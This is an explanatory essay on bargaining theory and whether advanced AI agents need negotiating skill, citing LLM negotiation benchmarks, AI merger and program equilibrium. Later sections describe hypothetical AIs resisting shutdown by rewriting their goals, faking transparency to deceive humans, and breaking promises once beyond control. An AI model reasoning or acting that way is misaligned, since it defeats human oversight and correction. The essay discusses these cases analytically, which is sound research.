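# Do Advanced AI Agents Need Bargaining Skill, and Can the Demands of Negotiation Outgrow Their Capability?

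## What bargaining is, and what skill at it could mean

Bargaining is any attempt by parties with partly opposed interests to agree on how to divide something. Examples include haggling over the price of a used car, wage talks, and negotiations over out-of-court settlements and arms treaties. Economists have had a mathematical theory of bargaining since 1950, and political scientists later used much the same mathematics to explain war. For a long time, the parties they studied were people, firms or states. Companies now use language models in procurement and sales, and more capable AI agents may later bargain over larger matters, often with one another.

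Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, might work for different owners and want the same scarce resource, such as time on a computing cluster. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published in June 2026, uses a simple model of such an encounter. Each agent reports a demand and what it will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource accordingly. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob one for 70%, the demands add up to 120%, and each agent carries out its fallback, which may be to leave the resource alone or to start a conflict over it. DiGiovanni also mentions bargaining over legal settlements, compensation for an AI's labour, and the rules of conduct for a successor that two AI systems train jointly.

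Do Alice and Bob need bargaining skill in addition to general capability? Can talks between two excellent negotiators still fail? As AI agents become more capable, does the difficulty of their negotiations grow faster than their ability to negotiate? The answers depend on what bargaining skill means. It is hard to draw a definition from the classical theory because its main results leave skill out.

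### Joint value and share

Suppose the cluster time is worth $100 to whichever agent uses it, and the agents can divide it in any proportion. If they don't agree, Alice can make other arrangements worth $20 and Bob can make arrangements worth $10. These fallback payoffs are their *outside options*. Agreement yields $100 in total and disagreement yields $30, so the *surplus*, the amount the two gain together by agreeing, is $70. An outcome is *efficient* if no other available outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. With a single sum of money, every division of the full $100 is efficient, however unequal.

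An efficient deal takes more work to reach when there are several things to trade. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two people, Bill and Jack, who own nine small objects between them and may swap. Jack owns a pen worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, a toy worth 4 to Bill and 1 to Jack, and a knife worth 6 to Bill and 2 to Jack. Bill owns a book worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack. If these numbers are dollars, moving the four objects to the person who values them more creates $18 of *joint value*. Bill gets all of it, since Jack gives up goods he values at $4 and receives a book he also values at $4. A cash payment of $9 from Bill to Jack would then leave each of them $9 better off, changing each person's *share* but not the joint value.

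Without cash, how the gains are divided can affect how large they are. In Nash's solution to the barter version, Bill compensates Jack with a whip, a bat and a ball, though the ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a total of 17. The total would have been 18 if Bill had kept the ball.

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) distinguishes the "efficiency" aspect of bargaining, the search for mutual gain, from the "distributional" aspect, where more for one side means less for the other. Business schools teach the same distinction as creating and claiming value. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui et al., 2026), a set of negotiation tests for language models taken from business school courses, measures the two separately, as the size of the pie and each side's share. The study also had 23 pairs of business students, at the end of a negotiation course, negotiate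 a job offer with several terms. On average, the pairs realised only 87% of the joint value available.

### Nash's solution

Nash wanted a rule that would pick one outcome from any two-party bargaining situation, and he set three conditions for it. The parties should never settle on an outcome if another would be better for both. If they would choose a certain outcome from a range, they should still choose it when some of the other outcomes are removed. And if the situation is symmetric, they should gain equal utility, where utility is a number that measures how much a party values an outcome, set to zero for no agreement.

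Only one rule meets all three conditions: choose the outcome that maximises the *product* of the two parties' gains over no agreement. The scale of each party's utility is arbitrary, so we can rescale both until the outcome with the largest product gives each party a gain of 1, which puts it at (1, 1). No available outcome can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. A symmetric square with one edge along the line where the gains sum to 2 can therefore enclose every available outcome. Within that square, a rule that meets the efficiency and symmetry conditions must choose (1, 1). Since (1, 1) was also available in the original situation, the rule must choose it there too, by the condition about narrower ranges.

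Suppose Alice and Bob have linear utilities, meaning that every extra dollar is worth as much as the last. If Alice receives x dollars, its gain is x − 20 and Bob's is (100 − x) − 10. The product of the gains, (x − 20)(90 − x), is largest at x = 55. Alice then gets $55 and Bob $45, each $35 above its outside option, and the product is 1,225. An even split would give 30 × 40 = 1,200. Alice gets more than Bob solely because its outside option is better. If that option rose to $40, Alice's payment would rise to $65 without any improvement in how it argues.

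### Patience

Nash's rule specifies an outcome but not the negotiation that leads to it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the negotiation. One party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. The parties have a reason to agree early because delay makes a deal worth less to them. Let a dollar received one round later be worth d1 dollars now to the party that proposes first, and d2 dollars now to the other. A value close to 1 means the party is patient.

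The solution comes from asking what each side could get by refusing. Call x the opener's share when the opener proposes, and y the second party's share when the second party proposes. The opener need offer no more than the other would get by refusing and proposing next, which is y one round late, so 1 − x = d2·y. By the same reasoning 1 − y = d1·x. Substituting one equation into the other gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2).

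If Alice makes the first offer and the discount factors are d1 = 0.95 for Alice and d2 = 0.90 for Bob, Alice gets 0.10 / 0.145, or about 69%. Bob accepts the remaining 31% at once because waiting a round to make its own offer would bring 34.5%, which is worth the same 31% today. Going first helps Alice only a little, since Alice would still get about 66% if Bob opened. Patience matters much more, because with the two discount factors swapped, Alice would get only 34% even when going first.

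The outcome is harsher in Rubinstein's other case, where each round of delay costs each party a fixed sum. If the opener's cost is lower, the opener takes everything. If it is higher, the opener keeps only an amount equal to the other party's cost for one round. When the parties are dividing a dollar, a one-cent difference in their costs per round can decide who gets nearly all of it.

The two theories can give different results when the parties have outside options. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, report that in alternating offers a party's option to leave has no effect unless it beats what the party would get by staying. If Alice and Bob are equally patient and the rounds are very short, each can expect about $50 from continued bargaining. Alice's threat to leave for $20 and Bob's threat to leave for $10 are then not credible, and the result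 is close to $50 each, where Nash's rule gives $55 and $45. If Alice's outside option were $60, the threat would be credible, but Alice would get only about $60, just enough to make staying worthwhile, where Nash's rule would give Alice $75. The results differ because the fallback payoff in Nash's model is what follows if the parties do not cooperate, while in the alternating-offers model a party must break off the talks to collect it. An agent that knew both theories perfectly would still have to judge which one fits the talks it is in.

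### The price of a fight

Sometimes the alternative to a deal is a fight over the whole prize. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses this case to ask why states ever go to war, given that every side loses something by fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 1, A wins a fight with probability p, and fighting causes losses of a to A and b to B. A can expect p − a from a fight, and B can expect 1 − p − b. A therefore gains from any peaceful share above p − a, and B gains as long as A's share is below p + b, so both sides do better with any division between those limits than with a fight.

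With p = 0.7 and costs of 0.1 each, the range runs from 0.6 to 0.8. Fighting would leave A with 0.6 on average and B with 0.2, and would use up the other 0.2. The width of the range always equals the combined cost of fighting, so a more costly fight leaves more room for a deal. In Fearon's example, two parties have even odds of winning $100 in a fight that would cost each of them $20. Each expects $30 from fighting, so both do better with any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31.

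The result needs three assumptions. There must be some true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. Neither party can like gambling so much that it would prefer a coin toss for the whole prize to a guaranteed half. And the parties must be able to divide the prize finely. Fearon thinks none of these assumptions is especially strong, and notes that side payments or links to other issues can make most disputes divisible. Fights still happen, mainly because parties have private information that they have reason to misstate, or because they cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

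Fearon's range does not determine where the parties will settle within it. Under Nash's rule, with the two expected payoffs from fighting as outside options, A's share is p + (b − a)/2, which is 0.7 in the example. If fighting reduced B's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, the top of the range would rise to 1.0 and A's share would rise to 0.8, because B's outside option would be worse.

### Where the formulas put skill

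Outside options, patience, the odds of winning, the cost of fighting and the order of moves determine these results. None of the formulas contains a term for skill, so the predicted division is the same however well an agent negotiates.

Nash's bargaining theory deliberately leaves out skill. Nash assumed that the two bargainers are "equal in bargaining skill" and described the symmetry condition as an expression of that equality, a reading he did not disavow until 1953, according to the encyclopedia entry *John Forbes Nash Jr*. Before Nash, as Binmore and colleagues recount, economists tended to think that the outcome depended on a vague "bargaining ability" and that theory could add little. Nash's theory made progress by setting ability aside. Binmore and colleagues list "How can I improve my bargaining skills?" among the psychological questions that their approach excludes.

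One version of Nash's rule treats the parties unequally by putting weights on their gains before multiplying them. If Alice has a weight of 0.6 and Bob 0.4, Alice receives 60% of the $70 surplus on top of its $20, or $62 in all. Economists usually call these weights bargaining power. But the weights are inputs, and the rule gives no way to tell whether Alice's is larger because it is better placed or because it bargains better.

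Skill could still make a difference. A theory that assumes both parties are equally skilled, and rational enough to reach the predicted outcome, cannot show what happens when one is more skilled than the other or when both are bad at bargaining. The formulas also take as given facts that the parties may have to find out. To arrive at $55, Alice has to know or find out that Bob's outside option is $10. To offer 31% and no more, Alice has to know how patient Bob is. Much of what people call skill consists of finding out such facts and acting well on them.

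### Skill and power

Bargaining *power* consists of the advantages of a party's position, such as a good alternative to a deal, patience, or strength in a fight. Bargaining *skill* is the ability to find good deals, win a good share of them, and avoid needless breakdown, given that position. In principle, one can separate the two by swapping the negotiators and keeping everything else the same, so that any change in the result is due to skill.

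Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did almost exactly this with 13 language models in *TERMS-Bench*. Each model played the same 1,800 price negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller, against the same simulated counterpart. Fixed rules, partly random, decide the counterpart's prices, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. Since every model faces the same positions and opponent, differences in the results come from the models.

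Eleven of the 13 models closed at least 97% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible, yet the share of the surplus they captured ranged from 52% to 69%. A simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer captured 39%. The best models earned about 77% of what the best strategy against this counterpart would have earned. The test shows that skill can vary widely even when bargaining position stays the same. However, it measures skill against only one kind of opponent, which cannot study the model and change its approach.

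Schelling distrusted the words "power" and "skill" because they suggest that the advantage goes to the strong or the clever, when often it does not. In his example, a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to look as stubborn as a truly stubborn person. The definitions used here avoid this problem because they count something as power or skill only so far as it helps, so strength and intelligence do not automatically count as either.

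Schelling also shows that a bargainer can use skill to change the balance of power during the talks. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if the price exceeds $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth, so a seller who knows about the bet can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet is a clever move that changes the buyer's position, but whether the buyer could make it depended on the law of wagers, which is itself a matter of position. If the seller has meanwhile made an equally firm commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale.

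### The parts of skill

"Bargaining skill" covers several abilities, and an agent may have some without the others. One is finding joint gains, for example by noticing that Bill values Jack's pen more than Jack does, or that an employer would gladly accept a later starting date in exchange for a lower salary. Another is inferring the other side's limits and priorities from what it offers and says. An agent must also be able to make credible promises and threats, and to know when to walk away.

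Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that AI agents could identify what the other side wanted and still fail to profit from it. They had copies of one language model, Qwen3-235B, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some runs, one side received a ranked list of the other's priorities. By the middle of the talks, the informed agents had identified most of the other side's main concerns in their written reasoning, but this did not improve their results. On a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for an ideal deal, sellers who knew the buyer's priorities averaged 0.40, against 0.45 for sellers who did not. Buyers averaged 0.72 when the seller was informed and 0.65 when the seller was not.

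The small fall in the sellers' result could be partly chance, but they clearly did not gain. The informed sellers used their knowledge to please the buyer and asked for little in return. Even without that knowledge, sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got about the same price as those who did not. The final price was much more closely related to the first figure mentioned than to how much either side cared about price. Requiring each agent to write down what it would give and what it wanted in exchange before every offer did not make the deals more efficient.

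When both agents had the other's list, their agreements came closer to efficient ones, so the information raised the joint value even though it didn't improve the share of the side that held it. The experiment used Qwen3, and Cosentino and colleagues repeated it on DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and stronger systems may do better. But the newer models in TERMS-Bench show a milder form of the same gap. Grok 4.20 estimated the counterpart's hidden traits more accurately than any other model but captured only 60% of the surplus, a middling result.

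Believable promises are harder to study in this way, because both experiments end when the parties agree and nobody has to keep a promise afterwards. Schelling advised that the easiest way to persuade someone of something is to make it true, as the buyer does with the bet. AI agents may be able to do this in ways that people can't. DiGiovanni mentions further training that builds a commitment into a model, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings and might let the other side check that the commitment is there. Having such tools is as much a matter of an agent's position as of its skill, though the agent would still need judgement to choose what to commit to and when.

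Walking away is a skill because sometimes no good deal exists. If the most a buyer will pay is less than the least a seller will take, the right result is no agreement, and an agent that treats every closed deal as a success will get this wrong. Zhu and colleagues used such a case to screen models before their main tests. In TERMS-Bench, a third of the negotiations had no price that could benefit both sides. Twelve of the 13 models never closed a deal in these 600 cases, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so about once. The models differed far more in whether they recognised that no deal was possible and said so, or kept making offers.

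## The case that capable agents will need no separate bargaining skill

The models in these tests negotiate unevenly, but that may be temporary. The most optimistic view of advanced agents is that nobody will need to teach or test bargaining skill separately from general capability. Among sufficiently rational agents, skill might make no difference to the outcome. Agents might also stop haggling and settle their differences with devices that people don't have. Or they might acquire all the skill they need by becoming more intelligent. These claims are independent, and any one of them would be enough to support the optimistic view.

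### Skill among equals

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived his solution both from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation itself. In the version he published in 1953, he dropped the idea of equal skill and held that "bargaining ability" is not an issue between players who are rational enough.

On this view, a good haggler profits from the other side's mistakes. Someone selling a car acts reluctant so that the buyer will overestimate the lowest price the seller would take. If the buyer knows that price, the act is useless. If both of them can also work out the consequences of every offer and threat, neither can lead the other into a bad deal, and only their bargaining positions can affect the result.

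Nash's model of the negotiation shows how positions alone could fix a division. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a demand for part of their $70 surplus without seeing the other's. If the demands fit within the surplus, each agent gets what it asked for, and otherwise neither gets any of it. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly $70 is stable, because asking for more would wreck the deal and asking for less would waste money. To choose among these pairs, Nash made it slightly uncertain which demands would fit, then let that uncertainty shrink towards zero. Say Alice is asking for $50 and Bob for $20. An extra dollar on either demand adds the same small risk of breakdown, but Alice would be risking $50 and Bob only $20. Bob therefore has more reason to raise his demand, and Alice to lower hers. Their incentives balance only when each has $35 at stake, which leads to the same $55 and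 $45 as Nash's rule.

Neither agent has to persuade the other of anything in this model, but the model makes strong assumptions. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. Schelling's 1958 essay *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* lists three more assumptions from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa: messages arrive undistorted, agreements are binding and enforceable, and the talks don't change how the players value the outcomes. The theory doesn't cover an agent whose owner keeps its price limit secret, unless the agent can prove what the limit is.

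Fully informed and rational players can also waste time. Binmore and colleagues revisit the version of Rubinstein's model in which each round of delay costs each party a fixed sum. If the two costs are equal and no more than a third of the prize, the model has many equilibria, and in some of them the players refuse offers before they agree. The delay doesn't necessarily disappear when the players can make offers faster.

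The prediction of a single division can fail too. If two equally patient players can split a dollar only into whole cents, and a round of delay reduces the dollar's value to them by less than one cent, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think this case is usually unrealistic. It may be more realistic for AI agents, which could exchange offers in milliseconds and lose almost nothing by waiting another round.

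Schelling (1980) had a more basic objection. In the version of his essay in *The Strategy of Conflict*, he imagines two players who can have $100 as soon as they agree how to divide it, and who readily agree on $80 for A and $20 for B. He asks what mistake B has made. B expected A to demand $80, knew that A expected to get it, and knew that A knew this, and all these expectations were correct. Perhaps both players had seen a bulletin about another pair who split their money the same way. If B had held out for $50 while A expected $80, at least one of them would have been wrong, and an observer could not have said which. A theorist can call the 80–20 split irrational only by making equality part of the definition of rationality.

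Schelling thinks the players' real problem is to arrive at the same expectation. They can divide $100 to the nearest cent in 9,999 ways that give both something, so two people who each picked one at random would almost never match. They need a clue that both will notice and expect the other to notice. An equal split is a very good clue when the players have only numbers to go on, but in other settings something else may stand out more. Suppose they must divide 100 individual objects between them and time is running out. If one player has listed 80 objects as its claim, the other may have to accept, because there is no other list that both could settle on. Schelling concludes that a theory of strategy has to depend "on skill and on context".

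The economist John Harsanyi defended the symmetry condition against this objection. He argued that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to concede more than the bargainer would in the same position. According to *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, a history of the dispute, economists later developed only Harsanyi's side in full, though that does not make him right. Schelling granted that symmetry is convenient, since it often lets a theorist find a solution using mathematics alone.

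An optimist could reply that capable agents will be very good at spotting shared clues, especially if developers have trained them on much the same text. Two copies of one model would probably notice the same things. But spotting clues is itself a skill, so an optimist who makes this reply can no longer claim that skill disappears. Full information and equal rationality would remove only skill at misleading people. The agents would still have to work out which division each expects the other to expect, and a clue that settles the matter may favour one of them.

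### Merger

Agents could avoid much of this by merging into one. Wei Dai (2019) argues in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than people do, and on a larger scale, for example by combining their utility functions in a single agent.

In Dai's account, two agents with different goals each have a utility function, which gives every outcome a score. While they remain separate, each has to spend resources guarding against the other and preparing for a fight. They therefore create a combined function, which multiplies each agent's score by an agreed weight and adds the results. Then both agents rewrite themselves to maximise the combined function, or they hand everything they own to a new agent that does. Nobody has to enforce the deal afterwards, because neither agent wants to break it any more.

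Suppose Alice wants paperclips and Bob wants thumbtacks. Each owns 50 kilos of steel, and a kilo makes one box of either product. Each agent values its own product at the square root of the number of boxes, so that every further box matters a little less. As rivals, each spends 20 kilos on defences and makes 30 boxes, which it values at about 5.5. If they merge with a weight of one half each, the merged agent chooses p boxes of paperclips and t boxes of thumbtacks to maximise

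½√p + ½√t, where p + t = 100.

It makes 50 boxes of each. By Alice and Bob's old standards, this outcome is worth about 7.1 to each of them, because the steel that used to go into defences now goes into products.

Dai uses this to answer the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with laws that also protected human property. Dai argues that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves.

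However, some agents might not be able to merge. Dai gives the example of a *corrigible* AI, one that allows people to shut it down or change how it works. It seemingly could not merge with an AI that is not corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way, since the merged agent can't both accept and refuse human control. Some capable agents might therefore have to keep bargaining, which Dai expects to be a competitive disadvantage.

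### Agents that read each other's code

Agents could also stay separate and make their promises reliable by showing each other how they will decide. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out a basic version of this in 2004 and called it *program equilibrium*. His example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two rational players therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although both would prefer 3.

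Alice and Bob could instead each submit a program that reads the other's program and then makes the choice. Alice's program cooperates if Bob's is identical to it and defects otherwise. Bob submits the same program, so both cooperate and get 3. If Alice changed a line to exploit Bob, the programs would no longer match, Bob's would defect, and Alice would get at most 1. Since neither agent can gain by changing its program, cooperation is stable even though they play only once.

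Requiring an exact match is fragile, because a stray comma would ruin the deal. A more robust program would have to analyse what the other program will do, however it is worded, which is much harder.

### Whether agents could use these devices

Both devices assume agents that are more neatly structured than any yet built. Today's AI systems are neural networks, with no explicit utility function that could be added to another. Advising two such systems to merge their utility functions may be no more practical than advising two people to do so.

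Showing code has a similar problem. A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on a vast collection of numbers set in training. Reading them is more like studying a brain scan than reading a contract, so sharing them is not a practical way to build trust. An agent might instead run a copy of the other and watch how it behaves in different situations. For that it would need a test environment that the copy could neither recognise as a test nor escape, which human developers already have trouble building.

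Similar training may not help as much as it seems to, either. Evolution and upbringing shape people in very similar ways, yet people still fight. Even exact copies of an agent can work for different owners and pursue different goals on their behalf.

The optimist has two good replies. First, an agent that can redesign itself has reasons to make its values stable and explicit, because this would protect them from drift and manipulation and make deals easier. Second, merger doesn't strictly require utility functions. Two agents could negotiate the design of a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs, build it together, and transfer their resources to it, an option with no close human equivalent.

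The strength of the replies depends on whether agents can learn to understand systems as complicated as themselves. Joint construction is safe only if each builder can tell what the successor will want and whether the other builder has secretly added anything. Agents with very simple goals, such as making paperclips, would probably find it easiest to write those goals down and check them.

### Choosing the weights

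Suppose that the technical problems are solvable and that Alice and Bob can merge whenever they like. They still have to choose the weights. If Alice's goal has weight w, the merged agent makes paperclips and thumbtacks in the ratio (w/(1 − w))², with these results:

| Weight on Alice's goal | Boxes of paperclips | Boxes of thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 30 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 31 | 69 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
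| 0.6 | 69 | 31 |
| 0.67 | 80 | 20 |

Both agents do better by merging as long as Alice's weight is between about 0.4 and 0.6. Bob gets nearly all the gain at the low end of that range and Alice gets nearly all of it at the high end, so the agents now disagree over the weight instead of the steel.

Equal weights don't guarantee an acceptable deal, because the scale of each agent's utility is arbitrary. Suppose Alice doubles every score in the utility function she submits, and the agents then apply weights of one half each. The merged agent will make 80 boxes of paperclips and 20 of thumbtacks, and Bob would have done better to stay a rival. The agents could instead use a formula such as Nash's, whose result doesn't depend on the scale and is 50 boxes of each here. But agents that disagree about the weights may well disagree about the formula.

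Agents that merge have other terms to settle too. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance. (An AGI is an artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities like a person's.) Both adopt a new utility function with half its weight on each product. Then a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their new function, the extra thumbtacks the three can make together outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser has consented to each change and ends up working for a world without paperclips.

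It could have protected itself with a clause forbidding any later change that was worse by the standard of its original goal. The thumbtack maximiser would want protection too, since it has little reason to trust an ally when the next revision could easily remove that ally's goal of making thumbtacks. An agent that failed to think of such terms could lose everything it cared about. Thinking of them and getting the other side to accept them is bargaining skill in the ordinary sense.

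Program equilibrium also leaves open how the players divide the gains. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. For Alice and Bob's cluster time, that covers every division of the $100 in which Alice gets between $20 and $90. If Alice submits a program that insists on at least $80 for Alice, and Bob submits one that insists on at least $60 for Bob, the programs will not reach a deal, even though they can read each other's code.

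The devices would still be valuable. They could remove most of the work of enforcing agreements, and a merger could replace a long series of disputes with one negotiation. But that negotiation would matter far more than one over the price of a single sale, because a bad choice of how much weight to give each party's goals would affect everything the merged agent did.

### Skill as a product of intelligence

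An optimist can accept all of this and still not worry, because highly intelligent agents will be good at negotiating over weights too. Much of bargaining theory is mathematics, and an agent with a lot at stake has good reason to master it. A *superintelligence*, an AI far more intelligent than any person, would not need people to tell it which formula to use. If a better way to bargain exists, a superintelligence is more likely than people are to find it.

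Miller and colleagues go further and argue that an AGI would change its own goals to improve its bargaining position. This conflicts with the usual reading of the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If more intelligent agents understand game theory better and adjust their goals to match, their goals will depend partly on their intelligence.

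An agent would normally want to keep its goals. A paperclip maximiser that began to value thumbtacks, for example, would make fewer paperclips. Miller and colleagues give three conditions under which an agent would change its goals anyway. It must expect that adopting the new goals will serve its old ones better, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to see the change at least in part, since otherwise they would have no reason to respond to it.

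The paper opens with a story about a paperclip-making AGI that realises its programmers are likely to turn it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they could probably work this out. So it rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and later makes its code easier to read so that they can see the change. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they turned it off.

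An AGI could use the same method to make threats and to resist them. It might give itself a strong aversion to paying blackmailers and make that aversion public to deter them. It might even benefit from others' attempts to hurt it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser visibly changes its goals so that it hates green paperclips. Anyone who later wants to hurt it will make green paperclips, which serves its original goal of maximising paperclips of any colour.

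These examples support the claim that intelligence can supply bargaining skill, because an agent would need considerable foresight to think of such moves. They also show how hard it could be to know which move is right. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. An agent that had made itself unable to bear getting less than 80% would probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents would get nothing. Miller and colleagues say they are very uncertain how an AGI would change itself for negotiations, partly because nobody knows what negotiations it will expect to face.

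It is just as hard to decide whether an AGI should be able to lie. Suppose an AGI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AGI will learn which. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the surrounding fields if it can't tell. An AGI that everyone knows cannot lie will announce that the castle is strong whenever it is. If it says nothing, the attacker can infer that the castle is weak, so the AGI loses the castle half the time. If the AGI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its announcements and always raids the fields. If a raid is a loss of 10 and losing the castle is a loss of 100, the AGI that cannot lie loses 50 on average and the one that can loses 10. But in the story about the programmers, the AGI needed them to believe it, so being unable to lie would have helped.

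The ability to rewrite oneself also weakens reputation as a source of trust. People often keep promises to protect their reputations. But an agent that can win back trust by changing its goals has less to lose from breaking its word, so a record of kept promises will give others less reason to trust it.

Bargaining skill of this kind could also lead an agent to give up much of what it wanted to bargain for. Miller and colleagues describe a world in which many AGIs with the same technology compete to survive, and slightly worse performance means death. Each can gain resources by giving more weight to goals that make others treat it well, and less to the goals it started with. Any AGI that does this less than its rivals will lose to them. Eventually, the surviving AGIs give almost all the weight in their utility functions to influencing other agents. They could agree to limit this, but each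 would fear that the others were cheating.

Even if a superintelligence could work out how to bargain well, it might make important deals before it had done so. Advanced agents may well be successors of today's language models, in which case they will start with the habits they learned in training. An agent trained in a generally cooperative environment might learn to look for gains from trade, while one trained in a hostile environment might learn to look for weaknesses to exploit. Either might then negotiate in the familiar way without considering any other. In Cosentino and colleagues' car experiment, the informed sellers used what they knew about the buyer to please the buyer. One might expect this of models trained to be helpful assistants, although the experiment did not test whether that training was the cause.

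An intelligent agent will probably notice and drop a bad habit, as optimists expect, if the habit is only a means to something else. If an agent splits everything evenly because this usually saves time, it will stop when it sees that the habit is losing it money. But training may also teach an agent to value even splits for their own sake. Miller and colleagues' first condition is that an agent changes its goals only when the change looks worthwhile by its current goals. An agent that values even splits will count giving them up as a loss, and might keep the rule through a long run of poor deals. More intelligence would help it see exactly how much money it was giving up, but wouldn't make it care more about the money.

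If this is right, developers influence how advanced agents will bargain whether they mean to or not. They could train agents to examine their own bargaining habits and the consequences. They could also train prominent systems to divide gains by the same standard. If enough systems did so, later agents would come to expect that standard, much as Schelling's players might both expect the split they had seen in a bulletin. Developers would have to do either of these before they decide how to train the agents that make the important deals.

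## The case that a far stronger agent need not bargain with weaker ones

So far, Alice and Bob have had to bargain because neither could easily take what the other had. If Alice were far stronger, it could seize the whole prize, and neither agent's bargaining skill would matter much. Some people expect advanced AI to have such an advantage over humanity, and perhaps over weaker AI systems. They agree with the optimists that the most capable agents may not need bargaining skill, but this would be bad for the weaker side.

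### What the weaker side can get

Fearon's range shows how little there would be to negotiate over. Suppose the prize is worth 1, Alice would win a fight with probability 0.99, and fighting would cost Alice 0.001 and Bob 0.01. Alice can expect 0.989 from a fight and will accept no less, so Bob can get at most 0.011. Bob can expect nothing from a fight, so if Alice makes a single final offer, he will have to accept almost nothing. Nash's rule would give him 0.0055. Even a brilliant negotiator in Bob's position could gain only about a hundredth of the prize.

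On these numbers, a deal would still leave both agents better off than a fight, but the model leaves out the costs of bargaining. Alice would have to find out what Bob wants, check that Bob keeps to the terms, and accept that Bob could cause trouble later. If these costs exceed 0.011, Alice does better to fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses Fearon's model to study conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He leaves out far stronger systems because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows, and because no theory of strategy is needed to explain why a far stronger agent would harm a weaker one.

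A hundredth of a very large prize could still be a fortune to Bob. But if Alice wants as many paperclips as possible, giving him that hundredth would mean giving up a great many of them.

### Whether better reasoning would make a strong agent share

One hope is that a superintelligence would share its gains with people because of how it makes decisions. Agents that can read each other's code can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if they play only once. Under some decision theories, an agent should also consider that others may have predicted its choice and acted on the prediction. Such an agent might keep a promise even when it could no longer be punished for breaking it, since others may have helped it only because they predicted it would keep its word. People might therefore release a superintelligence in return for a share of whatever it later gains.

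However, under these theories an agent should cooperate only when the other side's choice depends on the agent's own. It should take advantage of an opponent that will cooperate whatever happens, and people who can't tell an honest AI from a dishonest one are that kind of opponent.

Suppose people release a paperclip maximiser because they think there is a fair chance that it will give them half of everything. If it keeps its promise, it ends up with half. If it was always going to break the promise, it looked just the same to them, so they released it anyway and it ends up with everything. Let h be the chance that people release an AI that would share, and c the chance that they release one that would cheat. Planning to share pays only if

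h × ½ > c × 1,

so people would have to be more than twice as likely to release the honest AI.

Asking for less makes the test easier. If people want only 1% of everything, the condition becomes 0.99h > c, and a slight ability to tell an AI that plans to cheat from one that doesn't seems to be enough. However, the AI decides whether to hand over their share after it has become powerful, when it can study how people tested it. If it finds that their tests could not have detected a plan to cheat, it knows that their decision didn't depend on whether it had one, so it has no reason to hand over even the 1%.

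If people would otherwise keep the AI locked up, it would have good reason to make its mind easy to read, but it would gain even more by only appearing to do so. It might also give signs of trustworthiness that only another superintelligence could check, so that it could cheat people and still make deals with its equals. People who could see through this deception would know enough about how AI minds work that they could probably build an AI that shared their aims, and would then have little need for the bargain.

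This is a strong argument against relying on a promise that the AI would have to keep only after it is beyond anyone's control. It is weaker against exchanges in which each side delivers while the other can still respond. It also does not apply to an AI that cares about people for their own sake, which would not need a bargain to treat them well.

### Trade, the cost of fighting and onlookers

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using small exchanges to build peace between people and AI systems. They first model the two as players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have other goals. If both sides hold back, each gets a payoff of 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, so by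 default both attack.

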